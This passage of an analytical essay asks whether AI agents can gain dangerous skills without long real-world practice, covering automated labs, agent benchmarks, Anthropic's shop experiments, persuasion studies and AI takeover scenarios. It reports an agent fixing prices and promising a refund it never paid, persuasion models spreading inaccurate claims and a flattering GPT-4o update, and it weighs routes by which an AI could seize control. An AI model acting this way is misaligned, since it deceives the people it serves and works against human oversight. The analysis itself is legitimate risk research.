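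Only 5.2% of participants with language models and 6.6% of those without finished the core workflow. The models seemed to help with some steps. In the group that had them, 68.8% of participants succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, though this difference could be due to chance. They also succeeded about six days sooner. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, possibly because videos show the hand movements.

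So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

The 2025 models are also out of date. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that this newer model beat every model SecureBio had previously tested on three of four tests of biology knowledge. But the 2025 models had already done well on tests of knowledge, so only another laboratory trial would show how much more the newer models help.

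### Laboratories run by agents

Laboratory robots make manual skill less important. In the largest recent example, OpenAI connected GPT-5 to a laboratory that the American company Ginkgo Bioworks operates remotely, to find a cheaper recipe for cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins using cell machinery outside living cells. GPT-5 chose the ingredients, a program checked that the robots could carry out the plan, and the robots mixed the ingredients and measured the protein yield. GPT-5 then used the results to design the next round of experiments.

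Smith, Wong and colleagues report in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* that the GPT-5-driven lab designed 29,527 mixtures in six rounds over six months. The best one made a gram of a standard test protein for $422, compared with $698 for the previous record, and produced 27% more protein per litre.

GPT-5 shares the credit with people, who prepared the ingredients, wrote the robots' procedures, and improved the DNA and the cell extract after the third round. They then gave GPT-5 internet access and the paper describing the previous record. The cost per litre fell from $1,676 to about $1,283, mostly because the new recipes used less cell extract and DNA. The amounts of these two ingredients were the same in nearly every mixture, so GPT-5 did not discover them by comparing mixtures. Its main contribution was finding combinations of the other ingredients that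 worked well with those amounts.

Robots can face something like the sim-to-real gap even when they work with real materials. The cheapest recipe made 3.04 grams of protein per litre in a small tube but only 0.29 in the tiny wells that the robots used for most tests, probably because less oxygen reached the mixture. A different recipe did best in the wells. When Smith and colleagues tried one of their recipes on 12 other proteins, they detected nine, and only six in large amounts.

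A simpler experiment tested how well a language model learns from results. Qin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories*, had a robot mix three food dyes with water to match a target colour measurement. Claude Opus 5 matched the three targets in 10, 23 and 11 rounds. Bayesian optimisation is a standard method that fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next test. It took 21 and 34 rounds for the first two targets and failed to match the third in 48. The comparison slightly favours Claude because Bayesian optimisation spent its first 12 rounds on random mixtures. There was also only one run per target.

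Still, Claude must have learned from the measurements, because the researchers had labelled the ingredients *x* and the readings *y*, and it didn't know it was mixing dyes. Older models often failed to learn from experimental results. Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025), in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, gave agents either real or shuffled results from gene experiments. On one dataset, an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet found an average of 59.4 hits with real results and 57.6 with shuffled ones. It was evidently relying on what it had read about the genes and ignoring the results.

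Agents can also direct more complicated chemistry. The agent that Möller and colleagues built raised the yield of a reaction from 30% to 59% in 23 experiments over five days. Its campaign cost less and used less starting material than one directed by people, though a technician first had to confirm that the vials were in the right places.

When experiments are slow, choosing them well can matter more than choosing them quickly. People still chose better than a language model in an earlier catalyst search that Möller and colleagues cite. Each side had 160 experiments, and the human team found a more active catalyst. The model needed about an hour of reasoning, compared with the team's 34.7 person-hours, but it kept testing similar mixtures and made errors that only people noticed.

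### Rounds per year

The table roughly compares how quickly an agent can design something, test it and use the result in the examples above, assuming that each setting keeps up its reported pace all year. The coding figure is based on the average attempt in the lighter sandboxes described earlier, with 128 running at once. The clinical trial is hypothetical, with a year to recruit patients and two years to follow them.

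| Setting | Time per round | Rounds per year | Designs tested per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding sandbox | 253 seconds | 125,000 | 16 million |
| Dye-mixing robot | 5 minutes | 105,000 | 105,000 |
| Reaction-yield experiments | 5.2 hours | 1,700 | 1,700 |
| Ginkgo's protein laboratory | 1 month | 12 | 59,000 |
| Clinical trial | 3 years | 0.33 | 0.33 |

How long a physical experiment takes depends on the process under study. The dye robot completes almost as many rounds as a single sandbox, but Ginkgo's mixtures usually had to incubate for 20 hours, which would limit the laboratory to 438 rounds a year even if everything else were instant. It completed 12 a year, so better automation could make it up to about 36 times as fast. Any further speedup would require a quicker test.

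Small volumes make experiments cheaper, which makes up for some of the delay. Kourabi and Patel put the cost of a biology experiment at hundreds to thousands of dollars. At Ginkgo, each mixture was 20 microlitres, so the ingredients of the cheapest recipe cost less than three cents, not counting the plates and the robots' time. Smith and colleagues think a laboratory like this can generate enough data for RL. One such laboratory would take about 20 years to test a mixture for every rollout NVIDIA used to train Nemotron 3 Super, though several laboratories could share the work.

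Of the five conditions of cheap experience, automation helps most with parallel copies and grading. A plate holds hundreds of small experiments, and a machine can grade them by reading a colour or a glow. Resets are easy but use up materials, because each attempt needs a fresh well. Automation improves speed only by removing the delays between steps. It does not ensure fidelity, since a result in a well may not hold in a tube, let alone in a patient.

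Automation can still shorten a long search considerably. *The convergent laboratory* (2026) describes an automated laboratory that tested 30 catalysts in two hours. With machine learning and human expertise, it found a record-setting catalyst in five weeks instead of an estimated 60.

### Waiting for patients

Clinical trials fail most of the five conditions. A patient can't start again after a harmful dose, and measuring a two-year outcome takes two years however many patients take part. Researchers can grade a treatment sooner by an early sign, such as whether a tumour shrinks, but this is less reliable because a drug that shrinks tumours does not always lengthen lives.

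Detecting rare harms also requires many patients. If a drug causes a dangerous reaction in one person in 10,000, a trial needs about 30,000 people for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. Faster reasoning doesn't reduce that number, though an agent might predict the reaction from chemistry or from records of similar drugs.

If a drug takes five years of laboratory work and seven years of trials, AI that made the laboratory work ten times as fast would cut the total from 12 years to seven and a half, an overall speed-up of only 1.6 times. This is consistent with Silver and Sutton's view that advances such as new drugs must wait for real-world trials.

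Designing better drugs could help more than designing them faster. About one in ten drugs that enter clinical trials reaches patients. If AI agents' practice in software and automated laboratories raised that to one in five, companies would need half as many candidates for each success, although each trial would take as long as before. Nobody yet knows whether AI-designed drugs will succeed that often, and finding out will take years of trials.

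## How agents do in paid work, business and persuasion

Outside training, an agent's success often depends on whether a client accepts the work, a customer pays or a voter changes their mind. These people may want things they never wrote down, and nobody can reset them after a bad attempt.

### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on 240 real projects that freelancers had already completed, in fields such as architecture, animation, product design and data analysis. The median project had taken the freelancer 11.5 hours. The agent receives the client's brief and files and has to hand in a finished product. Human reviewers then judge whether a reasonable client would find it at least as good as the freelancer's version.

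In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Many failures were basic, such as files that would not open, videos that stopped early and amateurish drawings. Thirteen months later, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported scores of 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

### Time horizons on software tasks

METR instead pays skilled people to complete self-contained tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. Agents then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve that relates their success rate to the human time. The time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. It measures task difficulty rather than how long agents work, and agents usually finish much faster than people do.

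In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimated horizons of up to 27 hours for public models and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The doubling time is more certain than the horizons themselves. In an earlier set of tasks, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis under different assumptions about the human times. This changed the doubling time by at most 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With an error of that size, the 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

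A rough calculation shows how the two measures compare. METR's curve has the form

success rate = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

where *t* is the task's length, *h* is the time horizon and *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose a model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks a fifth as long as its horizon, which makes *k* about 0.86. The curve then predicts how often it would complete a software task as long as the median freelance project:

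| Date | Time horizon | Predicted success at 11.5 hours | Best Remote Labor Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | 2.3 hours (GPT-5) | 20% | 2.5% |
| November 2026 | 27 hours | 68% | 41.3% |

Agents still do worse on the freelance projects than their software results suggest, but the shortfall has shrunk from eightfold to less than twofold. This comparison is rough, because the scores in a table row may come from different agents and freelancers do not time their work the way METR's testers do.

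Much of the shortfall may come from agents' poor vision rather than the messiness of real work. Many of the freelance projects involve images, video or 3D models, and METR (2026) reports that time horizons on visual computer tasks were 40 to 100 times shorter than on software tasks. Anthropic lists vision among Fable 5.2's improvements, which may help agents see and correct mistakes in their drawings.

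Neither measure tests whether an agent can deal with a client. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that required talking with the client or working in a team, so the brief is fixed from the start. METR's tasks also involve no other people. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that these tasks also rarely include penalties for mistakes or limits on resources, and concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. That goes too far, since scores on the freelance projects, which were chosen and graded quite differently, rose sharply over the same period. But an agent with a 27-hour horizon can't necessarily do any 27-hour job an employer gives it.

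METR has begun to test judgement more directly. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, the newest models' evaluation designs were rated "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, so models are improving at this kind of work too.

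### Work that employees hand over

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses the company's own records to estimate how often agents complete research tasks that employees want done. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated completion rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October 2026. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring training runs but only 25% of jobs writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

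Agents have a 50% success rate on these tasks at a length of about three hours, compared with 27 hours in METR's tests. Part of the difference comes from how people measure the hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that its testers come to each task without background, like a new employee. According to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a specialist who knows the project might be up to ten times faster. At that rate, a task that takes a specialist at OpenAI three hours would take a newcomer 30, and the two results would roughly agree.

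Naam finds a larger gap at higher reliability. By his calculation, agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Those tasks are 33 and 41 times shorter, respectively, than an extrapolation from benchmarks would suggest. If a tenfold difference in human speed explained part of the gap, a three- or fourfold gap would remain. Vague instructions and broken tools could explain some of the remaining gap, although Naam has already tried to adjust OpenAI's figure for them.

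An agent can be useful well below 80% if someone checks its work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that, in data from the first seven months of 2026, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed for OpenAI needed at least one human intervention. Even so, Infobae reports that 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers said they would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer who had a model from 2024.

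### Running a shop

An agent running a shop has to deal with customers who bargain, joke and lie. In Project Vend, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small self-service shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in spring 2025. The agent chose the stock, set prices, ordered from suppliers and talked to customers on Slack, while people from Andon Labs did the physical work. The shop began with about $1,000 and finished with less than $800.

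The agent could find suppliers for unusual requests, and it refused to order dangerous goods. Its main weakness was being too obliging. It gave discount codes to almost anyone who asked, and when employees requested tungsten cubes as a joke, it bought a batch and sold them for less than it had paid. It did not take up an offer of $100 for soft drinks that cost $15 online. For a while it told customers to send money to an account that did not exist.

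A second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, used Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5 and added shops in New York and London. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, but Anthropic had also given the agent records of what each item cost, better search tools and a rule to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. A second agent acted as chief executive, but it approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused. Employees could still talk the agents into bad ideas, including a contract to buy onions later at a price fixed in advance, which a 1958 US law forbids.

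Anthropic's employees were fairly gentle customers. When *The Wall Street Journal* installed a version of the shop in its newsroom that autumn, reporters persuaded the agent running it to give away its stock and buy a PlayStation 5. They also used forged board documents to overrule the agent acting as chief executive. The shop ended up more than $1,000 in debt.

Andon Labs also runs a simulated version, Vending-Bench 2, in which an agent starts with $500 and manages a vending machine for a simulated year. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 finished with about $8,000 on average. It agreed on prices with competitors and promised a customer a refund that it never paid, which would be bad habits to learn for running a real shop. A real customer might complain to the bank or warn other people, and a real competitor might report the price-fixing, but the simulation had no such consequences.

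### Simulated people

If a language model could imitate customers accurately, developers could practise on as many simulated customers as they liked. Language models already imitate people's survey answers well. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and gave each transcript to a language model, which answered a long social survey as that person. The model's answers matched the person's 85% as well as the person's own answers did when they retook the survey two weeks later.

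Models can also predict how groups respond to something new. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to predict the results of 70 survey experiments with American participants. Its predictions correlated with the real effects at 0.85, but they tended to be too large.

Zvi reports in *AI #196* that Colgate has replaced market research with simulated consumers and claims 90% accuracy. He expects this to work well for any single question but warns that optimising too hard against the simulation could turn up products that appeal only to simulated people.

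How much a simulation's errors matter depends on the kind of error. Suppose a company tests 1,000 slogans on simulated consumers whose ratings have a correlation of 0.9 with those of real consumers. If the errors follow a bell curve, the company loses little, because the winning slogan will be about 2.9 standard deviations better than average with real people, compared with about 3.2 for the best available. The loss can be larger if a few odd slogans get wildly inflated ratings, since a search through thousands of candidates will find them. Reinforcement learning increases this risk because it searches much harder than a marketing department does.

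All of these results concern answers to questions. An agent that works with people needs to know what they will do over weeks, after it has annoyed them or let them down, and a survey provides little evidence of that. Sutton gives the thoughts in another person's mind as an example of what a synthetic world will get wrong. His example is still somewhat convincing for long relationships, but less so for first reactions.

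### Persuasion

Persuasion in a single conversation is one of the few social skills that AI agents can practice on real people quickly and at scale. A conversation takes minutes, thousands can run at once, and each can start with a new person whom earlier attempts haven't affected. The agent can be graded by asking the person the same question before and after the conversation.

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest experiments, with 76,977 people in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with one of 19 language models about it, and rated it again. The conversations covered 707 issues, and control groups showed how much ratings would have changed anyway. When the researchers combined the most persuasive settings, the model moved people by an average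 of 15.9 points, and by 26.1 points if they had disagreed at first. A month later, 36% to 42% of a conversation's effect remained.

Learning from earlier conversations mattered more than model size. The researchers trained a second model on those conversations to predict which reply would be most persuasive, then had the chatbot generate several replies and send the one the second model ranked highest. This made a small open model with 8 billion parameters about as persuasive as GPT-4o. Packing replies with factual claims made them more persuasive, while tailoring the arguments to the person added little. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate, and in the most persuasive setup about 30% of the claims were inaccurate. The grader counted changes of opinion and did not check the facts, so this is close to reward hacking in which a person is misled.

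Effects on voters can be smaller. Before the 2024 US presidential election, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025, *Persuading voters using human–AI dialogues*) had about 2,300 Americans talk with a chatbot that supported either Harris or Trump. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, the effect on opposition voters was about 10 points.

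Participants in both studies were paid to talk with a chatbot, whereas most people can close the chat whenever they like. They also heard only one side, while in a campaign opponents respond. The experiments measure how far a chatbot can persuade someone who is listening, which is an upper estimate of its effect in an election.

### Negotiation, leadership and politics

A company with a popular chatbot could quickly learn to persuade. Suppose one style of argument shifts people's opinions 2 points more than another, and individual shifts have a standard deviation of 25 points. Detecting the difference reliably takes about 2,450 conversations in each style. If the chatbot holds 100 million conversations a day, the company could collect that many in a few seconds, though it would have to ask users for their opinions.

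A politician who stands for election every four years gets ten results in a 40-year career. If one campaign strategy wins 60% of elections and another wins 50%, it would take nearly 400 elections with each to tell them apart reliably. No two elections have the same opponents or the same economy, and a party that loses one can't run it again. Much the same is true of merging two companies, negotiating a peace treaty or keeping a coalition together through a crisis. People also learn these skills from few attempts, with help from mentors, history and a lifetime of smaller dealings with others. Language models have been trained on a great deal of that history.

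Games can supply some of the missing practice. Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players negotiate in private, form alliances and break them. In 2022 Meta entered its agent Cicero in an online league without telling opponents that it was an AI. Cicero had learned from self-play and from more than 40,000 recorded games with messages. Over 40 games it scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than once. This is strong evidence that an agent can learn to negotiate within fixed rules. But every player had the same goal, territory on the map, and anyone Cicero betrayed could start a new game the next day with no lasting harm. In politics, a large part of the job is working out what other people want, and people remember who betrayed them.

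An agent could also partly get around the shortage by practising the steps of a long campaign separately, such as drafting an offer or winning over one official. It would still not learn which early concession will cause trouble three years later, because nobody has enough examples to learn that from.

### What deployment adds

Deployment exposes agents to requests that no task designer thought of and to reactions from people with something at stake. Invented offices such as Cirrus Sleep can only approximate these. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trains a model directly on such reactions. Its *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025) describes the model, which suggests a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Cursor rewards suggestions that programmers accept and penalises those they reject. It can release a new version and gather the data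 for the next update in about two hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them 28% more often.

Whether a user accepts an agent's work is a good measure of quality for a line of code, because the programmer can usually see at once whether it fits. It works less well for advice, because few people come back months later to report that the advice was wrong. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o trained partly with a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which reflected how an answer felt. The model began to flatter users and endorse their bad ideas, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. The company later said that the ratings had probably weakened the signals that kept flattery in check. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes a similar problem with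 agents' work on OpenAI's research assignments, which can look complete but contain mistakes that need a lot of human correction.

It is hard to tell why agents improve after release. Between the two phases of Project Vend, Anthropic changed the model, the tools, the rules and the management, so the better results can't be attributed to any one of them. OpenAI warns that part of its agents' rise from 23% to 46% may come from researchers choosing different tasks to delegate. Employees also learn to write clearer instructions. The jump on the Remote Labor Index came after more than a year of larger models, better vision and more RL. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in AI capabilities was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers can grade practice automatically.

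Some of these causes are easy to separate. Anthropic could run the old model with the new tools, and OpenAI could give every new model the same fixed set of past requests. Isolating the effect of deployment data would be harder, because a developer would have to train two copies of a model, one with records of real use and one without, and test both on the same work. The rising scores alone therefore can't settle whether, as some critics of catastrophe scenarios argue, an AI system has to spend time in deployment before it can become superintelligent.

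## Which catastrophe scenarios need skill without long physical-world training

In these catastrophe scenarios, an AI system takes control away from people or kills many of them. The scenarios differ in which skills the system needs and where it gets them, so if AI systems need long deployment before they become very capable, some scenarios become much less likely and others stay about as likely.

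### Three premises

The disputed argument has three premises:

1. An AI system with certain skills could cause a catastrophe.
2. The system can acquire those skills from passive data and cheap practice.
3. It acquires them before deployment reveals them or gives people time to respond.

The interaction bottleneck is an objection to the second premise. None of the three premises is about motive, so even if all of them are true, the system might never use its skills to do harm.

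The conclusion needs every premise, so it is less likely than any one of them. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each has a probability of 0.5:

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125

If good evidence about practice in software raised the second premise to 0.9, the result would be

0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225

The evidence nearly doubles the probability but leaves it below one in four.

Multiplying like this is correct only if each probability is conditional on the earlier premises being true. The second and third premises are related, because outsiders see little of what a system can do when it learns inside a data centre. Suppose the skills would arrive unnoticed 80% of the time if practice in software and simulations is enough, and 20% of the time if it isn't. If both cases are equally likely, the third premise has an overall probability of 0.5. But the calculation should use 0.8, the probability when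 the second premise is true, which gives 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.2. Multiplying the overall probabilities would give 0.125, which is too low.

There may also be several routes to a catastrophe. If five independent routes each had a probability of 0.125, the chance that at least one succeeds would be 1 − 0.875⁵ ≈ 0.49. Ruling out one route would only lower this to 0.41. Real routes are not independent, since one good response could block several. If all five depended on the same third premise, the chance would be 0.5 × (1 − 0.75⁵) ≈ 0.38. An objection to one route therefore does limited damage to the overall argument, as long as each of the others would be enough by itself. But if a catastrophe needs several of these skills at once, their probabilities multiply again, and a single missing skill can prevent it.

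### Reed's five steps

Reed argues against the second premise on the grounds that nobody gets good at most things without practice, and that AI companies lack the data their models would need to practise most things. More efficient learning would not solve this, because most of the data do not exist. Simulations and synthetic data would not solve it either. Reed concludes that the data will only appear as companies deploy AI throughout the economy.

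The first step relies on AI models having uneven abilities. Reed says that an engineer at Mechanize spends about a week on each environment to repair one weakness noticed in a leading model. If abilities have to be added one at a time, automating AI research will not suddenly produce all the other abilities.

For the second step, Reed distinguishes descriptions of a task from records of people doing it. The internet is full of programmers' work because they do it in text, but for most other jobs it mainly contains commentary and advice. There is "no Github for closing a Series B" (a round of startup funding), for example. Claude writes well about strategy in the card game Dominion but isn't great at playing it, which Reed compares to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. A better learning algorithm doesn't solve this problem, because it gets more out of each example but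 still needs examples to learn from.

Reed doubts simulations because AI researchers confined to a data centre can judge their next model only by its test scores, and tests are imperfect. For instance, human maintainers would reject almost half of the SWE-bench repairs that automatic graders accept. An AI that improved itself against such tests might seem to approach superintelligence while learning little that works outside the data centre. The essay's title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

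The second reason, which Reed considers more speculative, comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek. People reveal what they want by what they choose, so data about whether they want a new product do not exist until it is on sale. No simulator could contain them before then, however intelligent it was. Reed accepts that a lab could recreate parts of the economy, for example by building factories and having workers wear cameras, but expects this to be slow and expensive.

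Earlier findings support some of this. Practice at online shopping cut one model's success rate at household tasks by more than half, and agents that had to invent a training method inflated their own results. But the first step is too strong as a general rule, because an agent that practised only two kinds of command-line work improved almost as much at six others. Companies can also create some of the missing records, as Figure did when it collected recordings of human behaviour for its household robots.

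Reed's conclusion is about superhuman ability in every field, but a catastrophe may need only a few skills. Unlike launching a product, breaking into a server doesn't require knowing what customers want.

### Narayanan and Kapoor on feedback from use

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, compare AI to earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, which they reviewed in draft, describes four stages in which researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people start using the products, and organisations and laws adapt. Developers often can't improve the method or the product until they see how it performs in use. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, became better at chess than any person after about three hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop,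 because each version had to drive in real conditions before developers could improve the next.

Narayanan and Kapoor also cite a hospital program for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in its developer's tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. Companies keep secret much of the knowledge an AI would need, and employees never write down much of the rest. New knowledge about medicine or economic policy requires experiments on people, and societies are unlikely to let AI developers expand these rapidly. Narayanan writes in his slides *AI as Normal Technology* that learning from the internet is over and that AI now "needs to learn by doing".

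The newsletter *AI as Normal Technology* argues that self-improvement would not lead to superintelligence, because an AI can't remove obstacles in the outside world by improving its own design. Technologik's *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* similarly argues that faster model development would leave these obstacles in place.

Feedback from use is sometimes much faster than this comparison suggests. Cursor, for example, can update its code-suggestion model within hours. The slow examples involve hospitals and roads, where mistakes hurt people and organisations are careful about what they adopt. Slow adoption also gives little protection against an attacker, who doesn't wait for the victim to adopt anything. Narayanan and Kapoor would rely on other protections against attackers, such as monitoring, automatic shut-offs and limits on what each system can access. They expect companies to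 develop these because uncontrolled AI is bad for business.

### Learning on the job

In August 2026, Patel and Greenblatt debated the same question on the Dwarkesh Podcast. Patel attributed much of AI's skill at coding to the billions of dollars companies spent on environments and expert examples. Nothing comparable exists for running a chip factory or getting a law through Congress. Patel thought a brilliant new graduate put in charge of negotiating with Iran wouldn't know what to do. Since running a successful business can't be reproduced in a software container, one generation of AI could not easily test whether the next was better at it.

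Greenblatt replied that an agent might not need to have practised the job. A developer could train it in a huge variety of environments where it starts with little information and limited resources, and where a mistake can leave it much worse off. The agent would learn how to learn quickly. If it were then employed at TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, it would pick up the work much as a new engineer does.

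Greenblatt's evidence is how quickly agents learn unfamiliar software. In an hour, a recent model may understand a very large program about as well as a person who has worked on it for a few weeks, though not as well as one with two years on it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, may have matched only a day of human work. Greenblatt also thinks most fields are shallow enough for a capable generalist to learn fairly quickly. Developers could check this by leaving some tasks out of training and running real-world trials that last a few days.

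Lampinen and colleagues trained small agents that used experiments to discover causal links they had never seen, which shows that this mechanism can work. But a program is unusually easy to learn about on the job, because everything it does follows from text the agent can read, and a test takes seconds. An agent in a government ministry would have to learn which officials distrust each other. Nobody has written that down, and a clumsy question could make the agent's position worse. In Project Vend, the agents running Anthropic's shops could still be talked into bad deals after months of trading.

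Reed also doubts that researchers could develop an excellent learning algorithm without a wide range of real problems to test it on. They could at least compare algorithms on new games and unfamiliar software, though this would not show which one learns best about people.

Patel and Greenblatt did not settle how far this skill would carry over, which Patel called an empirical question. Patel had long been sceptical of rapid self-improvement, but wrote after the conversation that Greenblatt had made "a pretty good case" that such a speed-up is plausible.

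### Whether a superintelligence needs trial and error

People argued about this in 2008, long before language models could do useful work. In *That Alien Message*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, argued that a superintelligence could learn far more from a little data than people do. He claimed that if it watched a falling apple through a webcam, it would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame. In *Thinkism*, Kevin Kelly of *Wired* magazine argued that intelligence alone could not cure diseases quickly, because cures would still require experiments on living things, which take time.

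Both could be right, because thinking of a hypothesis is different from confirming it. Newton's and Einstein's theories predict almost exactly the same fall for an apple on Earth, so no webcam could show which is correct. Intelligence helps by reducing the number of experiments needed. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely explanations for a disease. Ruling them out one at a time could take 999 experiments, or about 83 years at one experiment a month. If each experiment rules out half of the remaining explanations, ten are enough, which would take ten months.

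However intelligent a system is, it can't reliably identify the right explanation with fewer than ten yes-or-no experiments unless existing records rule out some of the explanations. A very capable system would therefore need much less trial and error than people do, but it would still need some wherever the records don't contain the answer.

### Five routes

Practice in software supplies most of the skill needed for a computer attack. The agent has to break into networks, move through them and avoid detection. Agents have taken over whole simulated company networks, but they have done much worse against active defenders. An agent can also practise evading defenders in software, because the defenders' tools are programs. It can't easily practise dealing with the people who respond to an attack, or predicting what happens when a hospital or power company loses its computers. It is also unclear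 whether a computer attack alone could cause a catastrophe.

Automated AI research does no harm by itself, but it could produce systems with other dangerous skills. Greenblatt's median expectation is that full automation would produce four or five years of AI progress in one year. Anthropic, which is pursuing such automation, acknowledges in *When AI builds itself* that systems able to build their own successors might increase the risk of people losing control. Agents have done well when practising on small experiments with a clear score, but badly when working alone on open-ended projects, and the largest training runs are too expensive to repeat thousands of times. Even complete success would not answer Reed's question of how the resulting system would learn about anything besides AI research.

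Engineering a disease requires knowledge of biology, practical laboratory skill and a way to test designs. Models already have much of the knowledge. But access to them did not clearly help novices with laboratory work, and most of the proteins that GPT-6.2 helped design failed to bind in laboratory tests. An AI working with a trained biologist doesn't need laboratory skill of its own, so the need for that skill protects less against misuse by experts than against an AI acting alone.

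A robot industry would need skill at engineering, managing factories and handling objects. Greenblatt describes an "industrial explosion" in which AI systems design chips and robots, and the robots build factories that produce more of both. Each round of building adds workers for the next. As an illustration, a robot workforce that doubled every year would grow about a thousandfold in ten years. If it doubled every three months, the same growth would take two and a half years.

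AI agents can learn much of the design work by practising in software and simulations, but skill at handling objects still depends heavily on real machines and recordings of people. A growing fleet of machines would gather more of that experience as it worked. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* notes that sceptics also expect regulations and the time it takes to build factories to slow automation. Nobody could hide an expansion of this size, so the third premise would depend on people failing to stop something they could see. Greenblatt worries that they might not understand the research and construction inside it.

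Easily repeated practice helps least with political manoeuvring. Patel's standard is an AI that could enter Texas politics in the 1940s and outmanoeuvre Lyndon Johnson. Chatbots can practise persuasion quickly on real people, but elections and treaties happen too rarely for much practice. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading someone to act against their own interests. The persuasion experiments described earlier don't test this prediction, because they measured opinions rather than actions.

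Greenblatt argues that an AI may not need political skill if it is good enough at research and engineering. Patel compared this to people arriving in the 18th century with steamships and machine guns, who could transform the country without understanding Parliament.

These routes are alternatives in some scenarios and steps in others. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a misaligned AI could move against humans as early as 2030, once it had automated enough of the economy to survive without them. An AI that destroyed humanity sooner would lose the people who run its power stations and make its chips. This kind of takeover therefore needs a robot industry as well as a weapon, so the bottleneck in physical skill delays it even if the AI is already an excellent hacker. The delay doesn't apply to an attack that kills many people but leaves others to keep the machines running,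 or to an AI that doesn't care whether it survives.

### Where "Alex" gets its skill

Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* describes a scenario that seems especially exposed to the sceptics' objection. A fictional company, Magma, trains a model called Alex in a laboratory, without direct access to the internet. Alex first learns to predict text and video, then to imitate people using computers. Finally, it practises a wide range of tasks by RL, including solving mathematics problems, playing games, writing software and giving business advice. By the end of training, it can do anything a scientist could do from a desk with a computer.

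Cotra assumes, without defending the assumption, that this training works. The essay takes the second premise as given and argues about what such a system would do. Even in its laboratory, Alex gets some experience of real consequences at real speed, because part of its score for business advice can depend on what happens when people follow the advice.

After Alex leaves the laboratory, Magma deploys many copies to do research and continues to train Alex on the results. The copies transform science and technology so quickly that people lose track of what they are doing, and the takeover comes only after that. Laboratory training has to make Alex a very good scientist, but Alex can learn more about the world during deployment, before it acts against anyone. A sceptic who accepts that agents can learn research in software has less reason to reject this scenario than one in which Alex takes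 over as soon as it is deployed.

Cotra chose the scenario partly because it is simple to explain, but considers a slower one more likely. In the slower scenario, companies train and deploy models continuously, and the first transformative systems inherit many years of experience from models already in use.

### Where the models in *AI 2027* get theirs

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed fictional forecast about a leading company called OpenBrain. Its models get their experience from several sources:

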